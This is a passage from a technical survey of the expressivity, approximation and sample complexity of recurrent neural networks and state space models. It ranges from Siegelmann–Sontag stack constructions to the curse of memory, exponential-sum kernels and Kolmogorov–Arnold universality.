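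Whether the network should pop depends on the state of the control unit, which seems to call for multiplying the stack value by a control signal. Jordan Pollack had earlier built a universal network from neurons that multiply, and conjectured that universality requires them. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that it does not, by using σ to switch terms off. Let c be 1 if the network should pop and 0 if it should leave the stack alone. The update is

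q_{t+1} = σ(σ(4q_t − 2a + 3c − 4) + σ(q_t − c)).

If c = 0, 4q_t − 2a − 4 is negative, so σ maps it to 0 and q keeps its value. If c = 1, σ maps q_t − 1 to 0 instead, and q becomes 4q_t − 2a − 1, which encodes the stack after the pop.

For a control unit with s states, the construction needs 12s + 50 neurons: 12s + 30 in four layers that take turns to carry out one step of the machine, 4 in a counter that keeps the layers in time, 5 for reading the input, and 11 for writing the output. Starting from a small universal machine designed by Marvin Minsky, Siegelmann and Sontag get s = 84, which gives 1,058 neurons. An earlier version, in *Turing computability with neural nets* (1991), used just under 100,000 neurons and ran exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag reduced the number to 886 and removed the fourfold slowdown of the 1992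 network. These are all upper bounds, and Siegelmann and Sontag considered 1,058 very conservative.

### Finite precision

The network can stay small because it stores its memory in the digits of two numbers. Each symbol takes one base-4 digit, or two bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit significand, so it can hold a stack of 12 symbols.

A stack of twelve 1s has the code 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which a 32-bit floating-point number represents exactly. Pushing a thirteenth 1 should give 1 − 2⁻²⁶, but the nearest available number is 1. Reading the top symbol still gives 1, and popping it gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 again, so the stack never empties.

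Popping also multiplies any error in q by 4, so after 11 pops an error of 10⁻⁷ exceeds 1/4, the width of the gap between the two kinds of stack. The stability conditions that give approximation over infinite time, and the contraction condition in the sample bound of Gonon and colleagues, exclude systems like this. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, points out that small enough changes to a network do not affect its computation over any finite time. For the stack, the size of change that is small enough shrinks by a factor of 4 with each extra symbol.

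A network of N neurons with b bits per neuron has at most 2^(Nb) states. It is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called the regular languages. The set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's is not regular, because a machine would have to store arbitrarily large counts to recognise it.

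In principle this is a severe loss, but a laptop also has finite memory and is therefore a finite automaton too. With 32 bits per neuron, 886 neurons have up to 2^28,352 states. The more practical problem is that the 1992 construction uses very little of this capacity, because it stores the tape in two neurons that together hold 24 symbols.

Siegelmann's thesis shows that the computational power of a recurrent network depends on the kind of numbers it uses as weights. In polynomial time, networks with integer weights recognise exactly the regular languages, and networks with rational weights solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Networks with arbitrary real weights can solve more problems, because the infinite expansion of a single real number can hold information that no program could compute.

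### The choice of arithmetic

Published results therefore appear to conflict, since some papers prove that RNNs are as powerful as Turing machines and others prove that they are only finite automata. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace the conflict to different assumptions about arithmetic. They argue that it is a mistake to treat finite precision as a small approximation error, because rounding changes the algebra. In 32-bit floating point, 1 + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴, so (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) gives 1. A proof that regroups a sum may therefore fail on a real machine.

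Their main example is a diagonal SSM whose multipliers are never negative, as in Mamba. They prove that it cannot count modulo an even number in floating point but can with unsigned integers. For example, parity is the number of 1s so far modulo 2. Unsigned 8-bit integers wrap around after 255, so 128 + 128 = 0, and a state coordinate that adds 128 for every 1 in the input tracks parity by alternating between 0 and 128. Floating-point numbers do not wrap around. A non-negative multiplier followed by rounding never reverses the order of two states, so if the same input keeps arriving, the state moves in one direction until it settles, instead of alternating.

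Precision can also grow with the logarithm of the input length, which places it between a fixed number of bits and unlimited precision. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, prove that SSMs with fixed-width arithmetic can recognise only regular languages, whereas diagonal SSMs with logarithmic precision can count. By tracking the differences between counts, the latter can recognise strings of n a's, n b's and n c's in that order. For a million symbols, a counter needs about 20 bits, while a Siegelmann–Sontag stack needs two million bits to store the symbols themselves.

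More precision cannot always replace more state coordinates. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues) studies a task in which the model receives one of N possible starting elements, followed by a series of functions written out as tables, and must apply the functions in order. An ordinary program needs to remember only the current element, which takes about log N bits. But in an SSM layer the update is linear in the state, so the layer cannot use its state to select which table entry to read. An SSM with L layers, d state coordinates per layer and p bits per number can apply L + 3 functions only if d²p is at least of order N/L³. With L + 4 layers, one coordinate and about log N bits are enough for the same number of functions.

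They also prove that an SSM layer with w coordinates of p bits cannot in general be replaced by one with a single coordinate of wp bits, or the reverse. If the model may write intermediate tokens while it is still reading, only the total number of bits matters, because those tokens carry information from the upper layers back to the lower ones. Intermediate tokens written after the whole input has arrived do not let the model avoid the lower bound.

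### Capacity grows with the length of the input

The power that unlimited precision gives a fixed-size network also makes distribution-free learning impossible. Suppose a universal network stores its program in the initial value of one stack, and training can change only that value. For any finite set of inputs and any labelling of them, some program consists of a table of those inputs and their labels. If running time is unlimited, the network can therefore label every finite set in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite even though it has only one adjustable parameter.

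With a limit on the length k of the input, the VC dimension is finite but depends on k. Koiran and Sontag (1998), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks*, bounded it for networks with w weights, counting adjustable initial values as weights. For inputs much longer than w, and ignoring constant factors, the bounds are:

| Nonlinearity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
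| Hard threshold, with outputs 0 and 1 only | w log(k/w) | w² + w log(wk) |
| Fixed nonlinear polynomial | wk | wk |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as σ | wk | w²k |
| Standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)) | wk | w⁴k² |

For a recurrent network with a linear update, w weights and input sequences of length k, the upper bound on the VC dimension is w log k. For a feedforward network, bounds on the VC dimension depend only on the number of weights.

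The lower bound wk comes from the same technique as the stack. In one of the constructions by Koiran and Sontag, a network with 142 weights reads sequences of 1,002 numbers. Ten of the weights are the initial values of numbers the network stores, and each has 1,000 binary digits. Each sequence is zero except at one of the first 1,000 positions, where it contains a whole number i from 1 to 10, so there are 10,000 sequences. At every step the network removes the leading digit from each of its ten stored numbers. When i arrives, it outputs the current leading digit of the ith number. Each sequence is therefore labelled by a different digit, and changing the ten initial values produces all 2^10,000 labellings.

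With 32-bit weights this is impossible, because the 142 weights have at most 2^(32 × 142) = 2^4,544 settings, far fewer than the number of labellings. In general, a network with w weights of b bits each has a VC dimension of at most wb, however long the input is. Koiran and Sontag give a related result for networks of n hard-threshold neurons that read bits. The state of such a network is n bits, and its VC dimension is at most of order wn + w log w, which does not depend on k.

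Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by adding noise instead of rounding. They prove that for sigmoid RNNs reading sequences of length T, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to wT. If every neuron's output receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, about w log(T/σ) examples are enough, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. With σ = 10⁻⁷, going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the noiseless lower bound by 1,000 but raises log(T/σ) by only 30%. They argue that noise below a computer's precision makes no practical difference, so logarithmic growth is more realistic. This argument is informal, because rounding errors are neither random nor independent, but counting the possible weight settings supports the same conclusion.

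Running a rule for more steps can also raise capacity when the rule reads its own earlier outputs, as a language model does. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that if a family of next-token rules has VC dimension D, running each rule for T steps and keeping only the final token gives a family of VC dimension at most of order TD. The growth with T depends on the family. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) constructs families whose growth matches the largest number of members of a chosen set of whole numbers that fit in an interval of length T. This grows like T for the set of all whole numbers, √T for the square numbers and log T for the powers of two.

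*On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (Doron-Arad and Mehalel, 2026) shows that, for a rule that thresholds a weighted sum of d inputs, the VC dimension rises from d to order d² once T reaches d², and never exceeds that order.

### Fixed feedforward networks

Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove that every fixed network in a very broad class of feedforward networks has finite sample complexity, so learning is possible even with no limit on the size of the weights. The class consists of networks definable in an o-minimal structure, which is a collection of sets and functions in which every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals. Polynomials, exponentials and the usual nonlinearities are definable in such a structure. The sine function on the whole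 line is not, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points, so the theorem is consistent with the infinite VC dimension of thresholds of sin(θx).

The theorem covers convolutional networks and transformers of fixed sequence length. The number of examples it requires has the form C(K + log(1/δ))/ε², where K depends on the architecture and is left unspecified. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish standard architectures, and that inductive bias, scalability and ease of optimisation are better grounds for choosing between them.

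The theorem covers recurrent networks only when they are unrolled for a fixed number of steps, which makes them feedforward networks. This agrees with the bounds of Koiran and Sontag, in which the VC dimension is finite for each number of steps k, but no single bound holds for all k. *Generalization of Elman networks* (1997) reports that a simple type of RNN has infinite VC dimension, and that a related measure for real-valued outputs grows with input length even when weights and inputs are bounded.

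Stability can remove the dependence on context length. For a class of sequence models whose memory fades exponentially, *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) proves a condition on the number of samples that has no extra factor for context length.

### Approximation that takes learning into account

An approximation theorem can use networks that no realistic amount of data would identify, as the stack construction does. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2023) proposes a definition that rules this out. A family F of networks approximates a class of targets to within an error ε, with sample complexity n, if some training loss has the following property. For every target G in the class, with probability at least 0.99 over n random examples labelled by G, the network in F with the lowest training loss has error at most ε on new inputs.

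The training loss may differ from the loss that measures the final error, and may depend on the weights as well as the predictions. Their results require this freedom, because a training loss that only counts mistakes leads back to the VC dimension. Transformers that generate tokens one at a time can imitate RNNs, so the VC dimension of these transformers is also at least of order wT, where w is now the transformer's width.

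Wei and colleagues use a loss based on the all-layer margin. For a correctly classified example, this margin is the length of the smallest change to the weights that would make the network misclassify it. The loss is 1 for a misclassified example, falls steadily as the margin grows and reaches 0 at a chosen margin γ. If a network with p weights, whose absolute values sum to at most α, has margin γ on nearly all inputs, then about α² log p / (γ²ε²) examples are enough. This number depends on p only through log p, so a network much larger than necessary needs little extra data.

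Building a network with a large margin is difficult. Consider a chain of 10,000 layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight of 1. The input is 1, and the answer is correct if the final output is above 0.5. Lowering every weight to 0.99993 reduces the output to about 0.497, even though the vector of weight changes has length only 0.007. To fix this, we can insert a function between layers that outputs 0 for numbers below 1/3 and 1 for numbers above 2/3. Each weight can then fall by as much as 1/3 before the output changes, so the margin is at least 1/3 at any depth. Rounding works here because the intended values are all 0 or 1, but the value of a Siegelmann–Sontag stack can have any number of digits, so there is no such small set of correct values to round to.

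Wei and colleagues use this method to show that feedforward networks can learn any Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, from a number of examples polynomial in the size of the circuit. They also show that transformers can learn Turing machines that have at most k states and an alphabet A and halt within T steps, from a number of examples polynomial in k, the size of A and log T. The theorem does not specify the polynomial, but they say earlier constructions would need a number of examples at least proportional to T.

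The transformer generates one vector for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the head's position in binary. To read the symbol in the current cell, the transformer uses binary search over its earlier vectors to find the last time the machine wrote there. For a run of T steps, this takes about log T attention layers. If the machine has never written to that cell, the transformer looks up the original input instead. When T is 1,000,000, a position takes about 20 bits, and the tape's contents are spread over up to a million vectors of modest precision instead of packed into the digits of one number.

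The result assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the all-layer margin loss, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge is computationally intractable. In earlier experiments by Wei and Ma, approximately minimising the loss improved generalisation. The theorem bounds approximation and estimation error together, but not optimisation error.

An RNN or SSM cannot copy this construction, because it cannot look back at its earlier states. For example, one Turing machine reads n bits followed by a position and outputs the bit at that position. It needs at most about n² steps on a single tape, and its number of control states does not depend on n. A recurrent network that simulates this machine must keep nearly all n bits in its state, because the position comes last. To simulate all machines that halt within T steps, the size of its state must therefore grow at least like √T, while the width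 of the transformer in the theorem needs to grow only like log T.

Wei and colleagues mention concurrent work that gives a finite-precision RNN an external memory that grows as needed, which restores the power of a Turing machine. That work does not bound the number of examples needed for learning. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's bound for noisy RNNs has the desired logarithmic dependence on T, but it covers only the estimation error. They do not show that noisy networks can simulate a Turing machine, and noise of 10⁻⁷ would corrupt a Siegelmann–Sontag stack after about 11 symbols.

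## Linear recurrences and targets with long memory

A Siegelmann–Sontag network stores the whole past in the digits of two numbers, whereas a linear recurrence stores only a set of averages of past inputs that fade at different speeds. The linear recurrence can compute much less, but it is simple enough that we can estimate how wide it must be to approximate a given target, and how that width depends on the length of the target's memory. Li, E and colleagues (2020) made this estimate in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They concluded that as the target's memory gets longer, the required width and the training time both grow exponentially.

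### Kernels and sums of exponentials

Li and colleagues work in continuous time. When the input x_t is a single number, their targets have the form

y_t = ∫₀^∞ ρ(s) x_{t−s} ds,

where the kernel ρ(s) is the weight of the input from s time units ago. By a classical representation theorem, a target has this form, with a finite total weight ∫|ρ(s)| ds, if it is linear and continuous, ignores future inputs, applies the same rule at all times and does not depend on the input at isolated instants. The last condition excludes an exact echo, which depends on the input at one instant.

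The theorems of Schäfer and Zimmermann and of Funahashi and Nakamura assume that a hidden dynamical system generates the target, but this setting does not. If a linear system with n state coordinates did generate the target, a linear RNN of width n would match it exactly.

The model is a linear RNN with m state coordinates,

dh_t/dt = W h_t + U x_t,  ŷ_t = c · h_t.

If W is diagonal, its kernel is

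ρ̂(s) = a_1 e^{−w_1 s} + … + a_m e^{−w_m s},

where every decay rate w_i is positive, so that the state fades. Other matrices W also allow exponentials that oscillate. Approximating the target therefore means approximating the function ρ by a sum of m exponentials. If the inputs stay between −1 and 1, the largest possible error in the output is the area between the two kernels, ∫|ρ(s) − ρ̂(s)| ds.

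The universal approximation theorem of Li and colleagues guarantees that for every such target and every ε > 0, some linear RNN has an error of at most ε at all times. Their proof substitutes u = e^{−s}, which maps times from 0 to infinity onto the interval from 1 down to 0. An exponential e^{−ks} becomes u^k, so a sum of exponentials with rates 1, 2, 3 and so on becomes a polynomial in u. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval.

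### The approximation rate

For inputs with d coordinates, let y_i(t) be the output at time t after coordinate i switches from 0 to 1 at time 0 while the others stay at 0. The slope of y_i is the kernel for that coordinate. Suppose that the first α + 1 derivatives of every y_i fade faster than e^{−βt}, and that the kth derivative never exceeds γβ^k e^{−βt} in size. Then for every width m, some linear RNN has an error of at most

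C(α) γ d / (β m^α).

- α is a whole number that measures how smooth the kernel is.
- β is the speed at which the kernel fades, so 1/β is roughly the length of the memory.
- γ measures the size of the kernel and its derivatives, relative to that fading.
- C(α) is a constant that depends only on α.

The number of input coordinates enters only as a factor, because a linear target treats each coordinate separately and the errors add up.

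The proof uses the same substitution with a different scale, then applies Jackson's theorem on polynomial approximation. The resulting network has equally spaced decay rates β/(α+1), 2β/(α+1), …, mβ/(α+1).

### Memory that fades like a power of time

Unlike the universal approximation theorem, the rate theorem requires exponential decay. Li and colleagues therefore consider a kernel that decays like t^{−(1+ω)} for large t, with ω > 0. A smaller ω means a longer memory. With the kernel (1 + t)^{−1.1}, for which ω = 0.1, half the total weight is on inputs more than 1,000 time units old, and 1% is on inputs more than 10²⁰ time units old.

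A power of t eventually exceeds every decaying exponential, so no β satisfies the theorem's condition. Li and colleagues therefore cut the kernel off at a time T. Ignoring older inputs adds an error of order T^{−ω}, and they estimate that approximating the rest of the kernel with width m adds an error of order ωT^{1−ω}/m. For a total error of ε, T must be of order ε^{−1/ω} and m of order ωε^{−1/ω}. Leaving out the factor ω and all constants, an error of 0.01 requires a width of 100 for ω = 1, 10,000 for ω = 0.5 and 10²⁰ for ω = 0.1. They call this the curse of memory, by analogy with the curse of dimensionality.

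The estimate of the second error is optimistic because it takes γ from the size of the kernel near time T. The theorem's condition also covers early times, when the kernel is much larger, so applying the theorem strictly gives an even greater width.

Either way, the width comes from one construction. Proving that long memory requires that width would mean showing that no other choice of exponentials works with a smaller one, and Li and colleagues leave such a lower bound to future work.

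### Slow training

Their result on training does not depend on that construction. They assume a diagonal W, white-noise inputs and gradient descent in infinitely small steps. The loss is then the squared difference between the model's kernel and the target kernel, summed over all times. The target is a kernel the model can represent plus a bump centred at a late time s, and training starts from weights that already match the representable kernel.

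At that point the loss is large because the model misses the bump entirely, but the gradient for a decay rate w_k weights the mismatch at time t by t e^{−w_k t}, which is tiny when t is large. Li and colleagues prove that the time needed to change the loss by a fixed amount is at least of order e^{cs}/s², for some constant c > 0. If c were 1, moving the bump from time 10 to time 20 would increase this lower bound by a factor of about 5,500.

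In their experiments, training went smoothly when the target was a sum of exponentials but stalled on long plateaus when the target was an Airy function, which oscillates for a long time before it fades. A tanh RNN trained with the Adam optimiser also stalled when learning the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere, so the stalling does not require a linear recurrence or plain gradient descent.

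The theorem applies to a particular starting point, however. If some decay rates start near 1/s, the network gets a usable gradient from the bump, because e^{−w_k s} is then about 0.37.

### Decay rates on a geometric scale

Numerical analysts have long approximated power laws by sums of exponentials. Beylkin and Monzón (2010), in *Approximation by exponential sums revisited*, start from the identity

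r^{−p} = (1/Γ(p)) ∫ e^{pu} e^{−r e^u} du,

where Γ is the gamma function and u runs over all real numbers. It expresses a power law as a continuous mixture of exponentials in r, with decay rates e^u. Sampling the mixture at equally spaced values of u gives a finite sum in which each decay rate is a fixed multiple of the one before.

For a fixed power and a fixed relative accuracy, the number of exponentials needed to approximate a power law provably grows only like the logarithm of the ratio between the longest and shortest times. McLean (2016), in *Exponential sum approximations for t^(−β)*, approximates t^{−3/4} between 10⁻⁶ and 10, a range of seven orders of magnitude. With each rate about 1.6 times the one before, 102 exponentials give a relative error of about 10⁻⁸. Merging the slowest ones reduces the number to 43 with almost no loss of accuracy.

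The method cannot approximate a pure power law at t = 0, because the power law is infinite there and a finite sum of exponentials is finite. For this reason, *An Efficient Exponential Sum Approximation of Power-Law Kernels* (2025) also restricts its approximation to times above some positive minimum. The kernel (1 + t)^{−(1+ω)} is finite at zero, so it does not have this problem.

The explicit bound of Beylkin and Monzón makes it possible to test the curse of memory on this kernel. They also show that their sums are positive and never exceed the power law by more than the chosen relative error, even outside the fitted range, so the error from very old inputs is at most the weight of those inputs. For an area of 0.01 between the kernels, the results are:

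| ω | Width of order ε^{−1/ω} | Exponentials that suffice with geometric spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 150 |

The width now grows like 1/ω, up to logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially in 1/ω, because the decay rates are spaced geometrically rather than equally. With T = 10²⁰ and equal spacing from 1/T to 1, 99% of the rates are above 0.01 and so describe only the last few hundred time units. Geometric spacing gives as many rates to the times between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ as to those between 1 and 10.

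So the exponential width comes from the construction, and a smooth power law does not require it. Other kernels that fade equally slowly may still need many exponentials. For example, a kernel with narrow spikes at late times is close to the copying task, which is hard for any linear recurrence of modest size.

### Slow decay rates and small weight changes

A small network may still be hard to find by training if tiny changes to its weights make it much less accurate. Wang and Li (2023) study this in *StableSSM* for SSMs with a diagonal transition matrix. They call an approximation stable if, as the width grows, the error tends to zero and changes continuously when the weights move by up to some fixed distance β₀.

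If an SSM whose weights stay bounded approximates a target stably, then the target's memory must provably fade at least exponentially. Approximating a power law requires decay rates very close to zero, and a change of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ can turn a rate of 10⁻⁶ into −10⁻⁶, so that the corresponding term grows instead of fading. For no term to grow under any change of size β₀, all the network's decay rates must be at least β₀, so its kernel must fade at least as fast as e^{−β₀t}.

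This is an inverse theorem, which Jiang and colleagues call a Bernstein-type result. It assumes that a model approximates a target well and derives a property of the target. In *Approximation and Optimization Theory for Linear Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Li, Han and colleagues (2022) also prove an inverse theorem for linear RNNs, relating the efficiency of approximation to the target's memory.

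The remedy is to train a different parameter, such as the logarithm v of the decay rate w. The network then uses w = e^v, which is positive for every v. Changing v by η multiplies the rate by e^η or e^{−η}, so the area under that exponential changes by a factor of at most e^η, however slow the decay is. For the sums of Beylkin and Monzón, which have only positive coefficients, moving every v by 0.001 changes the kernel's area by about 0.1% at most, at any width. Wang and Li prove that a family of such reparameterisations makes the approximation of linear targets stable when only the recurrent weights change, and they outline an extension to nonlinear targets.

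An SSM that stores w directly and one that stores v can compute the same kernels, and both are universal. Reparameterisation changes only how the parameters that gradient descent adjusts map to functions.

Wang and Li also compare parameterisations by the size of their gradients, and derive one that keeps the ratio of gradient to weight bounded: in discrete time, the multiplier is 1 − 1/(v² + 0.5). They trained image classifiers at seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5:

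- On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the model that stored its multipliers directly never did much better than chance, and it diverged at learning rates of 0.005 and above.
- At 0.005, the exponential parameterisation reached a test loss of 0.0238 and the new one reached 0.0235.
- At 0.05, the new one was far ahead, with a loss of 0.089 against 0.87.
- On CIFAR-10, the direct version diverged at every learning rate. The lowest loss belonged to the exponential version, 0.867 against 0.870.

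The average scores on the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks with long inputs, were 86.09 for the exponential version and 86.48 for the new one. The experiments are much stronger evidence for using some stable parameterisation than for choosing a particular one.

Finite precision limits how close a multiplier can be to 1 without rounding to it, whatever the parameterisation. In 32-bit arithmetic, a multiplier of 1 − 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1, so the corresponding state coordinate does not fade at all.

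### Examples needed for a slowly fading kernel

Fixing a geometric set of decay rates also reduces the number of examples needed. Consider the kernel (k + 1)^{−1.1} over a million lags, with independent Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 1, as in the earlier linear filter example. By Beylkin and Monzón's bound, 24 exponentials approximate this kernel to within 1% at every lag. With their decay rates fixed, only 24 coefficients remain to be learned, and least squares reaches an excess error of 0.01 with about 2,500 examples. Learning all million kernel weights separately takes about 101 million examples. The reduction depends on knowing in advance that the kernel is a smooth mixture of decays, because the same 24 exponentials capture almost nothing of a distant echo.

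### Linear systems that are hard to identify

Exact representation by a small linear recurrence does not guarantee that its weights are easy to recover. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, consider systems of the form

s_{k+1} = A s_k + B u_k + H w_k,

where s_k is a state with n coordinates, u_k is an input that the learner chooses and w_k is random noise. The learner sees every state along one trajectory of N steps and has to estimate the matrix A to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is easier than training an SSM, where the data contain only inputs and outputs.

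They prove that for a certain class of such systems, every algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least

N ≥ (4^{n−3} / 3ε²) log(1/δ)

steps. With ε = 0.1, the factor in front of log(1/δ) is about 550,000 for 10 state coordinates and 570 billion for 20.

Their example is a chain. Noise enters at the last coordinate, and each coordinate passes a weakened signal to the one before it:

s_{k+1,i} = r s_{k,i} + r s_{k,i+1}.

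With r = 1/3, each link at least halves the signal, so its variance falls by a factor of at least 4, matching the base of the exponential in the bound. In a chain of 20 coordinates, the standard deviation of coordinate 2 is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Coordinate 1 receives noise of standard deviation 1 directly, which hides the influence of coordinate 2 almost completely, so estimating the weight between them takes a very large number of steps. Stronger inputs would avoid this, but their energy would have to grow exponentially with n.

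Tsiamis and Pappas also show that least squares needs only polynomially many samples when noise or inputs drive every coordinate directly. More generally, the number depends on the controllability index κ, the length of the longest chain from an input to a state coordinate. Their upper bound is a polynomial in n raised to the power κ, so it remains polynomial when κ is fixed. In simulations with least squares, the number of samples needed appeared to grow exponentially when κ was half of n, and polynomially when κ was 2.

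Tsiamis and Pappas point out that this theorem concerns error in A, whereas standard learning theory concerns error in predictions. In the chain of 20, an error of 0.1 in the hidden weight typically changes the prediction of coordinate 1 by about 10⁻⁷, while the noise has size 1. A learner that only has to predict the next state under the same conditions can therefore ignore the weight. The exponential lower bound is not evidence that linear recurrences need exponentially many examples for ordinary prediction.

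The weight matters if conditions change, for example if somebody starts to push coordinate 2 directly. It can also matter for control. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) proves exponential lower bounds for learning to stabilise certain linear systems with fewer inputs than states, and for learning to control them with low control cost. Difficulty in identifying the system is one cause, but *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) constructs systems that are easy to identify, because noise excites every part of them, and that still take exponentially many samples to stabilise. Two such systems can have nearly equal weights and produce similar trajectories, yet no single controller stabilises both.

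### Describing a system in few bits

Hutter, Gül and Bölcskei (2021), in *Metric Entropy Limits on Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that RNNs can "optimally learn" stable linear systems. They use "learn" in a different sense from sample complexity, and they note that they do not consider learning algorithms.

Their measure is metric entropy, the base-2 logarithm of the covering number. It is the number of bits needed to pick out a member of a class to within ε. They consider linear filters whose kernel at lag t is at most a e^{−bt} in size, and measure the distance between two filters by the largest difference in their outputs over all inputs of total energy 1. By an earlier result of Zames and Owen, the metric entropy of this class grows like

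(1/b) (log(a/ε))²

as ε shrinks. Halving b, which doubles the length of the memory, doubles this number. The class is small by the standards of approximation theory: for functions on a d-dimensional cube with a limited slope, the metric entropy grows like ε^{−d}.

Hutter and colleagues prove that RNNs with rounded weights reach this limit, so no other encoding of the filters uses fewer bits to leading order. Their network stores the most recent inputs in its state and shifts them by one place at each step. The output is a weighted sum of the stored inputs, and the weights are the kernel's values, cut off after M lags and rounded to multiples of ε/(2M). Only these output weights differ between filters, so only they need to be encoded.

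*Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Pan, Hutter and Bölcskei, 2024) extends the result to nonlinear systems whose memory fades exponentially or polynomially. These classes are so much larger that describing their growth takes a finer measure than the usual one, and RNNs reach the metric-entropy limit for them too.

The number of bits does set a lower bound on the amount of data needed. In the earlier filter example, the signal has a variance of about 50 and the noise a variance of 1, so each output carries at most ½ log₂ 51, or about 2.8 bits, of information about the kernel. Identifying one of 2^E clearly different kernels from such data therefore takes at least about E/2.8 examples.

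However, a training method may still need many examples to learn a target with a short description. For a = 1, b = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the network of Hutter and colleagues has M = 991 output weights, so it is a free kernel over 991 lags. Least squares therefore needs about as many examples as for the free kernel in the earlier filter example, even though this class includes decaying filters that a two-parameter recurrence can learn from far fewer.

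## Deep state space models as universal approximators

A single SSM layer is a linear filter, however wide it is, and most functions of a sequence are not linear filters. For example, the target y_t = x_t x_{t−1}, the product of the last two inputs, equals 1 when every input is 1 and also when every input is −1. Reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of a linear layer's output, so a layer that outputs c in one case outputs −c in the other, and at least one of the two errors is 1 or more. No linear layer therefore has a smaller maximum error on these two inputs than a layer that always outputs 0.

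Nonlinear functions between the layers let the model approximate the product above, whereas stacking more linear layers only produces another linear filter. The product equals ((x_t + x_{t−1})² − (x_t − x_{t−1})²)/4. The sum and difference are linear filters, so one layer can compute them, and a small feedforward network applied at each step can then approximate the squares. S4, an early and widely used deep SSM, also uses linear recurrences to carry information across time and nonlinear functions that act on each step separately.

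### A universal network with five layers

*State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (Wang and Xue, 2023) proves that stacked state space layers with nonlinearities between them can approximate any continuous function of a sequence of fixed length T. The proof uses a classical theorem to combine two simple networks.

A two-layer SSM can approximate any continuous function f applied to each element of the sequence. Setting both transition matrices to zero removes the memory and leaves a feedforward network with one hidden layer, U_2 σ(U_1 x + b_1), which can approximate f.

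A one-layer SSM can approximate any filter over T steps. The argument uses Li and colleagues' substitution u = e^{−s}, which turns sums of exponentials into polynomials. This argument does not determine how many state coordinates the layer needs.

It remains to express a general function of T inputs through filters and functions of one variable. Kolmogorov and Arnold showed in the 1950s that this is possible. In the version that Wang and Xue use, every continuous function f of d numbers between 0 and 1 satisfies

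f(x_1, …, x_d) = Σ_{q=0}^{2d} Φ( Σ_{p=1}^{d} b_p φ(x_p + qa) + c_q ),

where Φ and φ are continuous functions of one variable. The inner function φ and the numbers a, b_p and c_q are the same for every f, so only the outer function Φ depends on the target.

When d = T, five layers compute the formula. Two apply φ to x_p + qa for each value of q. One computes the weighted sum over p by filtering with kernel b_p. Two more apply Φ, and the output weights add up the results.

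For a sequence of 1,000 inputs, q runs from 0 to 2,000, so the network needs 2,001 outer terms, each with its own shifted copy of φ and its own filter. The width therefore grows at least in proportion to the sequence length.

The proof explicitly constructs only the output at step T. If the target applies the same rule at every step and treats inputs before the start as zeros, the same network also gives the earlier outputs after a small change to the constants. If the rule changes from step to step, a single Φ is not enough.

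### The cost of Kolmogorov's formula

In 1989 Girosi and Poggio argued that Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant to neural networks, because the inner function φ is so irregular that a network of smooth neurons can approximate it only with great difficulty, and because Φ depends on the target in a way that a fixed set of parameters can't capture. Kůrková replied in 1991 that approximation does not require the exact φ and Φ. She proved a version of the theorem that replaces both functions with sums of sigmoid neurons, and derived an upper bound on the number of neurons. Wang and Xue's proof uses the same idea, replacing φ and Φ with small feedforward networks.

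Kůrková's reply shows that such networks exist, but they cannot be small for every target. The cube of all possible inputs, [0, 1]^1000, can be divided into 4^1000 smaller cubes of side 1/4. We can build a target by placing in each small cube either a bump that rises to 1/8 at the centre or a dip that falls to −1/8. These targets are not steep, since changing every input by at most δ changes the output by at most δ. Two different targets differ by 1/4 at the centre of some cube, so no network can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2^(4^1000) such targets, so a family of networks that approximates all of them to within 0.1 needs at least 4^1000 (about 10^602) bits of weights.

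Because φ, a, b_p and c_q are the same for all targets, all this information has to be in the approximation of Φ. The 2,001 outer terms therefore leave out nearly all of the network size needed in the worst case. Wang and Xue's error bound also multiplies the error of the inner layers by the steepness of Φ, which the theorem does not limit. The same information count applies to any universal family, not just SSMs. Networks of practical size can approximate only a small fraction of these functions, and the theorem does not identify which ones.

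### A width that does not depend on length

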